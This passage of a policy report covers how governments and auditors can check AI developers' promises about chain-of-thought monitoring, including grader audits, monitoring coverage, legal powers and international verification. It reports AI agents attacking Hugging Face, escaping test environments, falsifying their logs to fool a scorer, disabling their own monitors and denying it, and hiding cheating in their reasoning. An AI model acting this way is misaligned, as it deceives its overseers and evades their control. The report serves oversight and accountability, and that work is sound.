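4. Search the change log for edits to the graders' inputs, and examine episodes from just before and just after each edit.
5. Draw sample episodes from a full index and trace each one from start to finish: the prompt, the CoT, the actions, the grader's input, its score, and the reward used to update the model. Recalculate the reward. If the result doesn't match, the auditor has to find out what else changed it.
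6. In some episodes, swap the CoT for a different one, leave everything else alone and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than it does between repeated runs on identical input, the CoT is affecting the reward.

Redwood Research suggests the last step as a test a developer could automate and run at scale. The test can't replace reading the inputs, because a grader might see the CoT but be influenced by it too rarely for the test to detect this.

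Redwood Research also estimates that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the inspector knew to look for CoTs. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that n random episodes include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula supports the estimate, but it also implies that a sample of the same size quickly becomes less likely to catch an error as the error gets rarer.

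| Disclosed error | Share affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Opus 4.6, the smaller error | below 0.01% | below 1% | at least 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 episodes by hand is impractical, so finding errors that rare calls for an automated scan like OpenAI's. The auditor can test the scan by planting chains of thought in a copy of the grader inputs and counting how many the scan finds.

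Errors also cluster in particular training environments. A reader's comment under Redwood Research's post quotes Anthropic as tracing the 8% error to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments. An auditor should therefore sample from every environment. Extra samples from the end of training would also make sense, because Redwood Research thinks even a few exposed episodes there could affect behaviour.

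Redwood Research's admittedly speculative estimate is that Anthropic could have noticed the problem in a few person-hours and built a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments in a couple of person-weeks. An outside audit would take longer because staff would have to explain the code. The developer would also have to reveal how it rewards its models, information that is valuable to competitors, so the auditor should read the code on site and take away only the findings.

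An audit that finds no problems covers only the training runs the developer declared. To look for undeclared runs, the auditor can compare the developer's list with records of how the developer used its chips.

### Pressure that no record labels as such

Even if the audit finds that no grader ever saw a CoT, the training might still have made the model's reasoning less honest. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI's Model Transparency team, found an example involving a KL penalty, a routine training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before the training. They told open models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. A model trained without the penalty said in its CoT that it was cheating, while one trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did.

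The team saw the same pattern when it repeated the training from different random starting points. One plausible explanation is that the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged it from starting to. The researchers describe the work as a small set of follow-up experiments, and it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in frontier training. But an auditor reading a run's configuration would see the KL penalty as an ordinary number, not labeled as a rule about the CoT.

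Redwood Research suggests that a model may learn to conceal its reasoning from training on an earlier model's outputs, as well as through spillover from training on answers. In the post about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mostly because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering, and that the accidental exposures matter less.

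For these reasons, the reviewer thinks activists and companies shouldn't focus too much on preventing direct training on CoTs. The warning is fair, because a clean audit doesn't prove that a model is monitorable. A government should still do the audit, because developers can promise to keep CoTs away from graders and can control whether they do. To check for the indirect effects, the auditor should test the monitorability of saved copies of the model from before and after each major stage of training. If the score drops, repeating the stage with one setting changed could identify the cause, though this would be very expensive for a large run.

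An auditor may also find rewards that are meant to improve the CoT. Researchers have begun testing rewards for making a model's CoT and output carry more information about each other. In their experiments, this kept models from obscuring their reasoning even when the training also penalised what a monitor saw. A flat ban on training against the CoT would rule out such methods. If a commitment allowed them, the developer would need to declare every reward that uses the CoT and show that monitorability didn't fall afterwards. Otherwise a company could describe almost any reward as an improvement.

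### What stored reasoning adds

If the developer has kept the raw CoTs, an investigator can find out why a model did something, even long afterwards. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is the best-documented case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included raw CoTs, and on a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. The copy held more than 70,000 messages and files.

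About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the attack. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators depended on the stored records because they couldn't repeat the experiment.

Much of the agents' attack on Hugging Face during a hacking test was based on a mistaken belief, which would be very hard to infer from a log of commands. Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped to find out how this scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the agents reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database, so their actions alone would have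 suggested that they wanted the answers, but many could already work out the answer to their task.

The CoTs also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Some wanted to alter their own transcripts, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A safety team would respond differently to each motive. The board messages would have revealed some of this, but the investigators found them hard to interpret without context. A CoT can also leave things out, so the agents may have had reasons they didn't write down.

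The choice of transcripts affected how much the investigators learned. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Wijk and colleagues write that the later visits substantially deepened their understanding. A search for known signs of misconduct tends to find misconduct people already know about, so an auditor should ask for everything from a given period or system.

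Stored reasoning also lets a developer test a new monitor on an old incident. OpenAI replayed the July records through its strengthened system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that no independent validation of this reconstruction has been published. The test was also fairly easy, because OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying the incident. An outside evaluator could make it harder by adding records of incidents the monitor's designers hadn't seen, and could include plenty of harmless work to measure false alarms.

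Stored chains of thought take up space and may contain private information, and a competitor who stole them could train on them. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty raw snippets, though their private report contained over 100. A government could reduce the privacy and theft risks by leaving the archive with the developer. It could still require the developer to keep the chains of thought for a fixed period, together with the actions, the model version, the monitor's verdicts and the time of each step.

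It is easy to forget to record when each action happened. OpenAI's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and could check their method against only 20 exact ones.

### Missing and altered records

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the record of the attack was incomplete. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The messages on an earlier board were lost when OpenAI replaced the affected server on 6 July, before the attack, as part of fixing a security problem. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

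Some of the surviving records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show an action or result that differed from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They couldn't rule out subtler changes, and they note that agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure after the period they studied. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, and some remarked in them on whether a test had worked, so in this case the reasoning helped show where the action log was wrong.

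To estimate how much was missing from their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor can use the same method on any two records that the developer keeps separately, for example by drawing connections at random from a network log and looking for them in the agents' transcripts. If the auditor finds all 100 items in a sample, the share missing overall is probably below 3%.

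The method doesn't work if the same fault or intruder affected both records. Developers should therefore copy logs, as they are written, to storage that neither the agents nor the teams under audit can change. An auditor should also ask for a record of every deletion, including routine ones, because the loss on 6 July seems to have been a side effect of a sensible repair.

### Checking how much activity a developer monitors

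OpenAI said on 29 October 2026 that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune. It said it monitors most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Monitoring coverage had been much less complete before. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off during the evaluations in which the July incident began. IT Brief UK had earlier reported OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. For agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger, METR later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

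The two figures cover different traffic and probably different dates, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the first would have thought the system was nearly complete.

METR's estimate comes from a pilot it ran with Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The pilot assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and the researchers hadn't verified OpenAI's later fixes, so the pilot neither confirms nor refutes the October claim.

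"Monitored" can also include traffic that was meant to be reviewed but wasn't. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If that rate had applied to all the traffic in METR's estimate, the share reviewed would have been between 68% and 85%.

OpenAI's new system first checks many workloads with lightweight classifiers that look at the model's internal activity and don't read its CoT. NDTV Profit reports that a model then reviews whatever these classifiers flag, plus a random 5% of what they clear. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model. For the other workloads, OpenAI could truthfully report 100% coverage even though no monitor had read most of the CoTs.

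An auditor could check a coverage figure as follows:

1. Count the agent activity from a source that the monitoring team doesn't control, such as the servers that run the models or the company's internal billing.
2. Match each session to a monitor's verdict, and list the sessions that have none.
3. Report separately how much activity was eligible, how much a classifier screened, how much a model reviewed with access to the CoT, and how many of the resulting alerts a person opened.
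4. Break the results down by type of work and by model. If dangerous-capability tests make up 1% of sessions and none are monitored, overall coverage could still be 99%.
5. Plant some harmless test cases in ordinary traffic and see whether they produce the expected alerts.

The fourth step would have exposed the gap in July. The count of opened alerts also matters, because an alert may not reach anyone immediately. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, but false alarms have kept the company from turning on round-the-clock paging for all its workloads.

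A coverage figure can go out of date within days. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents switched off or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs on 3 and 6 October, and that one of them denied it afterwards. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. A yearly audit would probably miss lapses like these. A daily comparison of the server count with the verdict count would be better, with an alert to both the auditor and the company when the two diverge.

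### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can explain what a record means and what it leaves out. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. One said the company had sometimes trained agents to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why the agents so readily took instructions from one another. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators couldn't have learned either fact from the July transcripts.

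They didn't pursue the point about training because it was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. To do that, an investigator would need the training records and people who remember why each run was set up as it was.

An interviewer should ask each person about things they handled themselves and then compare the answers with records, because general questions such as "Do you protect the CoT?" tend to get general answers.

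| Whom to ask | Question | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who builds training environments | What does your grader receive, and how did you check? | Grader inputs from that environment |
| An engineer who maintains the reward system | Who can change what graders see, and when did someone last do it? | The change log |
| A researcher who reads training transcripts | Has anyone suggested penalising CoTs for their length, language or tone? What happened next? | Run configurations from before and after |
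| A security responder | What was the last alert you handled, and what did you do? | Alert records |
| A former employee | Where would you look for a breach? | Whatever the person names |

The interviewer should speak to people separately, without a manager present, and include some the company didn't suggest. In the METR and Redwood Research pilot, by contrast, company staff accompanied the researchers on site.

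Testimony is especially useful for establishing intent. The training records for Opus 4 could show that graders saw the CoTs, but not whether anyone had told the engineers to prevent it. If several engineers independently say they never heard of such a rule, the company probably failed to communicate its policy. If one says that a manager knew about the exposure and told the team to carry on, the same records become evidence of a deliberate breach. The interviewer should then look for messages or other witnesses, since one person may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

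Some answers can't be checked. When Redwood Research described its scenario about hidden power-seeking goals, OpenAI staff said that they thought it was unlikely but that they couldn't share their reasons. An auditor should record a statement like that as the company's opinion and ask to see the reasons in confidence.

Whistleblowers can report a breach that no auditor thought to ask about, but they take a considerable personal risk, and the law protects only some of them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who writes reward code may not be among the employees it protects. General whistleblower laws mostly cover reports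 of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise about the chain of thought may not be illegal.

A government that wants to hear from staff should write protection for them into the commitment itself. The protection should cover contractors and former staff, override confidentiality agreements for reports to the regulator, and provide a channel outside the company. Those who receive the reports need enough technical knowledge to see why a message such as "the office-task grader gets the whole transcript" matters.

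Honest and well-protected staff may still not know about a breach. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. An engineer in one group might assume that shared code removed the CoT before grading, while the engineer who maintained that code assumed each group removed it. Both would tell an interviewer in good faith that the graders never received it. The auditor can look for such gaps by listing every step between the model's output and its reward and asking who has personally checked each one. If nobody has checked a step, the auditor should examine its records first.

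## Using legal powers to obtain and test evidence

An auditor can read grader inputs or question engineers only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to cooperate, and at the end of 2026 the law rarely requires this. Among authorities in the EU, the US and the UK, the European Commission has the clearest power to demand access to a general-purpose model and test it. American states can penalise a developer for misleading the public or ignoring its own safety framework. The UK's testers need the developer's consent.

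| Law | Who can act, and against whom | What the developer owes | Since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through its AI Office, against providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, information and access to the model, on request | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
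| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, against developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, release reports, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, against large frontier developers | Published safety protocols and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
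| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), against most businesses | Documents and testimony in an investigation | Long-standing | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

None of these four laws requires a model's reasoning to be readable. Each applies to the chain of thought only through another duty, such as managing risk or telling the truth.

### The European Union

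Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Under Annex XI, those documents cover much that outsiders can't see, including the model's architecture, its training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer that rewarded its model for tidy CoTs would arguably have to record that. This makes Article 91 the best legal route to evidence about training practice.

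Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention chains of thought, so a developer might offer only its ordinary interface, which shows summaries. The Commission could reply, with good reason, that nobody can test monitorability from a summary and that the wording allows for more than an API, but the argument could take months.

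The Commission also has to connect its request to a duty in the Act. The closest is in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and assess and mitigate the risks. If a developer relies on CoT monitoring to catch rogue agents, a fall in monitorability weakens one of its mitigations, so the Commission has an obvious reason to ask about it. A developer that claimed to rely on other safeguards would have stronger grounds to object.

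The safety and security chapter of the code of practice requires companies that sign it to describe the model's architecture and training at a high level in their Model Report and to justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. They must also state foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on reading its model's reasoning should therefore name a loss of monitorability as one of those conditions, and an evaluator could later hold the developer to that statement.

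The chapter mentions reasoning directly twice. It lists chain-of-thought transparency as an example of an emerging safety mitigation, which is optional for signatories. It also calls for signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version and to its chains of thought "if available". This is the closest thing in European rules to a right to read raw chains of thought. But a model that reasons without writing has no chain of thought to make available, so a developer could comply in full while its model became much harder to monitor. The chapter also exempts models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed.

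The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that it meets its duties under the Act in some other way.

The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its coverage of internal models. The Act mostly applies once a provider places a model on the market, and its recitals exclude models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could limit the model with its least readable reasoning to internal research, or delay releasing it in Europe, which would leave the Commission few grounds to act.

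### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 is weaker than the AI Act in most ways, but it can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow its framework. If the framework states that a monitor reads the CoT of every internal coding agent, the developer violates state law by running those agents with the monitor off.

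However, the developer decides what goes into the framework. It can leave out monitorability, or remove a commitment later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The law also bans a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The exception matters because honest companies correct their figures. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration in the tests. A law that treated every correction as an admission would discourage companies from publishing them.

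California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but the developer has to report the episode only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents that switched off their monitors in October might meet the deception condition, but two interrupted coding jobs probably don't show that level of risk. OpenAI would then not have to tell the state about the incidents, even though they were good evidence about how well its monitoring worked.

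Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models the public never sees. The office does not receive the full assessments, though, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. California and New York don't require audits, so Illinois's could be the first regular outside checks under an American state law. How much the audits reveal about reasoning will depend on whether auditors can demand raw CoTs and grader inputs, or can only confirm that the company followed its own written procedures.

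For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million in Europe, or 3% of turnover, but only about 0.005% of turnover for one violation in California, ignoring the exchange rate. A fine that small won't outweigh the savings from a less readable architecture, so the state laws probably work mainly through publicity and the threat of litigation.

### Federal action against deceptive claims

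The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To establish deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. It can seek documents and testimony with a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena, and ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses.

The FTC could challenge a specific claim more easily than a vague one. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. That statement would be difficult to prove false because it describes an aim without specifying how interpretable the chain of thought must be. Training records could much more easily disprove a claim such as "Our automated graders never see the chain of thought." The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers.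 Someone asking a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't choose it for its monitorability, but a bank that lets AI agents move money might.

A company can avoid most of this risk by making vaguer promises, or none. Enforcement against deception therefore works best alongside a rule requiring developers to publish specific claims.

### The White House Joint Commitment

In September 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes four undertakings. Each company will adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and will empower an internal team to run them. An external auditor will evaluate whether the company has done both. An independent board committee will oversee the team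 and review the auditor's reports.

Internal controls could easily include CoT monitoring, and a thorough auditor would want to know how often the monitor missed something. But as Cato describes them, none of the four undertakings sets a standard for readable reasoning. The company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of licensing, but a company unhappy with a demanding auditor could look for an easier one.

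The commitment is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, but Cato suggests that publishing it could let the FTC punish a company that breaks it. Cato broadly welcomes the document but objects that nobody knows which agency would decide whether controls were "robust", what sanctions would follow, or whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. A new developer that hadn't signed would have no obligations under the commitment.

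The executive branch has already acted forcefully without settled rules. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An executive order of 2 June only asks companies to submit advanced models for federal testing, up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. In August the administration still hadn't published the testing framework. The government could therefore block access to a model more easily than it could obtain the evidence to decide whether blocking was justified.

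### What Congress asked OpenAI

Several members of Congress tried to get such evidence by letter after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 August, they complained that OpenAI had yet to release the relevant logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because the company still hadn't released them.

In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked more technical questions. He wanted to know how OpenAI had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight and record-keeping. He also asked whether METR and Redwood Research had received unrestricted access to prompt logs for the whole rogue operation, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had limited them to one week of data. The answers would help an investigator establish whether OpenAI tested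 monitorability before committing to a design, and whether the outside investigation could have missed earlier activity.

Senator Chris Van Hollen's letter of 10 September bears most directly on reasoning transparency. According to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026), he pointed to the decline in Astra's CoT monitorability and asked OpenAI to do the following by 17 September:

- explain publicly what risk standard it had used to approve Astra's release;
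- state whether it had evaluated the model with US government agencies;
- disclose any similar safety incidents after the Hugging Face attack and the discovery that its agents had used a German website to communicate;
- give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Van Hollen wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show that they were sufficiently monitorable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as Shah and Dragan propose, but he didn't specify what would count as sufficient.

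In a brief public response quoted in Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans pointed to the company's "extensive investigation" and its published report on Hugging Face, but didn't explain the release standard for Astra. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports Van Hollen's later demand that AI companies be "accountable, liable and responsible for any harm they do", and mentions no reply to his letter.

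None of these letters could compel an answer, because an individual member of Congress has no power to demand documents. A committee can issue a subpoena, but in practice it needs the majority's support. Senator Josh Hawley was better placed than Blumenthal or Van Hollen because he chairs a subcommittee in a Senate that his party controls. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions and demanded records by 1 October. His request covered rogue behaviour in general, but records of how OpenAI handled it could include the CoTs.

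CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general also sought information from OpenAI about the incident. They can follow a request with a subpoena if they suspect a breach of their own states' laws.

### Recognising private verifiers

Governments with few specialists could let private bodies do the checking. The state would recognise independent verification organisations, which would assess developers against safety standards and could lose their recognition if they did the job badly. California's SB 813 proposed a version of this in 2025. In an early draft, developers that passed the assessment would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct.

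The legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification, but also a reason to prefer lax verifiers, since a certificate gives the same protection in court however easily they obtained it. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. A register helps by making misconduct visible. Having the state assign verifiers would help more, though the shortage of qualified people would make this hard at first.

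The state should recognise only verifiers that can obtain raw CoTs, choose their own test cases and report a decline in reasoning transparency to the regulator without the developer's permission. A verifier that reviews only policies could certify a developer whose graders had been reading CoTs for months.

### What the UK can do by agreement

The UK has some of the most experienced government testers but the weakest legal position. UK AISI is part of a government department, and no statute gives it power over AI developers. It sees only what companies agree to show it, including Astra's CoTs, which it read before release.

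It could not have compelled OpenAI to give it more time to finish its tests, or to let it process full CoTs with other companies' models. It also can't demand training records, require a company to keep old models available, or block a release. Other British regulators do have compulsory powers. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information about how a company handles personal data. Those powers might incidentally cover some CoTs, but Parliament didn't design them for testing whether a monitor works.

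When access is voluntary, companies may show a trusted partner more than they would show a regulator looking for violations, and the institute has published findings obtained this way. But companies are most likely to restrict access when the results are getting worse. A modest statute could keep the cooperative relationship and provide a fallback, for instance by letting the institute require raw CoTs and a minimum testing period whenever a developer reports a decline.

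### One decline and the authorities that could respond

Suppose a San Francisco developer releases Model B in the EU and the US in February 2027. According to its system card, a monitor reading both actions and CoT catches 72% of Model B's harmful acts, down from 90% for Model A. The developer has signed the EU code, and its California framework lists CoT monitoring as a safeguard for internal agents.

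| Authority | Could it get the raw CoTs? | Could it run its own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, by a formal request | Yes, with its own staff or appointed experts |
| FTC | Yes, if it is investigating a possibly deceptive claim | No power to demand access for general safety testing |
| California or New York attorney general | Probably, by subpoena in an investigation of a suspected violation | No testing power under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
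| Congressional committee | Yes, by subpoena, if the majority agrees | No |
| UK AISI or federal testers in the US | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Individual senators, most other governments and the public | No, they can only ask | Only on the released product, without raw CoTs |

The Commission would start with the Model Report, which it should already have. It could then request the raw CoTs behind both scores, an index of all the test runs, the monitor's instructions and the documents on how training changed between the models. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing or for supplying incomplete or misleading information, so a selective answer would be risky.

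If those records didn't explain the decline, the AI Office could consult the board of member-state representatives and run an evaluation. It might use 400 undisclosed cases for each model and choose its own monitor, as in the sample clause for a domestic rule. Even if the evaluation confirmed the decline, the developer wouldn't have broken the Act merely by scoring 72%. The Commission could require further mitigation if the evaluation gave rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it could restrict or withdraw the model. The developer would presumably argue that monitoring actions makes up for the loss, and the Commission would need test results on that too.

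California's attorney general would have a narrower case. The developer admitted the decline, so its card isn't misleading on that point, and the case would depend on whether the developer followed its framework. If it promised there to run a monitor that "reliably detects" sabotage, and internal tests showed the monitor missing 28%, the attorney general would have grounds to investigate. There may be no violation if the developer promised only to run a monitor and did so.

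UK AISI might produce the best technical analysis, and might do so before the release. But if the developer declined to share Model B, the institute would have only the card and what it could learn from the public product.

### Accountability for systems nobody can read

O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They write that AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026. Besides Hugging Face, their examples include OpenAI's agents attacking the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents submitting a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaping a test environment and hacking several companies.

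Legal procedure gives their argument a good deal of support. Courts and regulators usually need to establish what happened, why, and whether the responsible party could have prevented it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' chains of thought were the main source of information about their motives. A court deciding whether the developer had been negligent would want to know those motives, because each suggests a different precaution the developer might have taken.

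Unreadable reasoning could also benefit the company responsible. If its model reasons in internal states, the company can say that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour. A developer that stores clear CoTs, by contrast, creates evidence that others can use against it. Unless the law corrects for this, liability gives developers a reason to prefer models that leave less evidence.

One correction would be strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agents cause regardless of fault. An injured business would then have less need to know why an agent attacked it. This weakens the accountability argument for reasoning transparency where the aim is compensation, but not where it is prevention, because a regulator would still need to know whether the cause was a bad instruction, a flaw in training or deliberate concealment. A court also should not treat a model's chain of thought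 as a confession without checking it against action logs and training records, because it may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

### Whether the law should prescribe a design

Support for some kind of binding rule has broadened. Blumenthal wants to mandate independent auditing through his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national rules. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company's proposals include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. A binding rule would keep careful developers from losing business to careless ones, though OpenAI would presumably also prefer a single national rule to many state ones.

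Requiring a particular architecture is much harder to defend. Monitoring is a young field, and UK AISI notes that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many of its techniques work and where they fail. A statute that required today's best design might remain in force after better methods had appeared. Some systems also don't need readable reasoning. If a model produces a mathematical proof that software can verify line by line, a user can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it.

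A duty to keep reasoning readable could backfire. A developer facing fines for garbled CoTs has a strong reason to train its models to write presentable ones, and that training can teach a model to hide its intentions. Penalties for hiding evidence or skipping tests carry much less of this risk.

Cost is a further objection to broad duties. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. Storing and processing every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractical, and several companies that don't share data each hold part of the record. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time safety classifier could raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. These problems are serious for a law that covers every business using an agent, but less so for a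 duty on a handful of frontier developers to store the CoTs from their own tests and internal agents, which already run on systems those developers control.

Strict rules might also push customers abroad. In August, five Democratic senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models could lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended access to Anthropic's models, though share prices can rise for many reasons. The senators objected to an opaque process and wanted Congress to write a predictable one into statute, so their warning counts more against improvised bans than against legal rules in general.

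A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating the evidence developers must provide and leaving model design to them. The statute would require a developer to keep raw chains of thought and reward code for a fixed period, give a qualified evaluator access to them, and show before deployment or extensive internal use that overseers can still detect harmful behaviour. A regulator would set the tests and thresholds in secondary rules that it could revise each year. A developer could then adopt a looped or latent design if it proved, at its own expense, that its monitoring still worked. It would have to delay deployment and extensive internal use until it had done so.

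## Verifying commitments between countries

A regulator can fine a developer for withholding records or supplying false ones, but a government has no such power over a rival country. The rival writes the documents, employs the witnesses and may be skilled enough to forge evidence. It also won't hand over model weights or designs that the other side could copy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the country demonstrating its compliance the Prover and the country assessing it the Verifier. Under a mutual pledge, each country plays both roles.

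Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as developers training models across many small sites and armies using AI for secret work. They judged that countries couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also gives a hopeful assessment, but says most of the approaches it describes need years of research first.

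### An example pledge

Suppose countries A and B agree on this clause, with illustrative numbers:

> In any data centre with more than 100 AI chips, neither country will run a model whose opaque serial depth is more than five times that of a named open-weight model.

The clause caps opaque serial depth, which rules out long latent reasoning but allows a lightly looped design. It covers deployment, which is harder to check than training in one respect, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while far fewer chips can run the finished model.

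| Mechanism | What B would learn about A's pledge | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where A could run a latent-reasoning model | Inspectors could start now, if A let them in |
| Tamper-evident logs | What A claims its chips did, in a form A can't rewrite later | The cryptography is mature; logging hardware for whole data centres needs development |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared model produced the logged text | Possible in principle; needs equipment that both countries trust |
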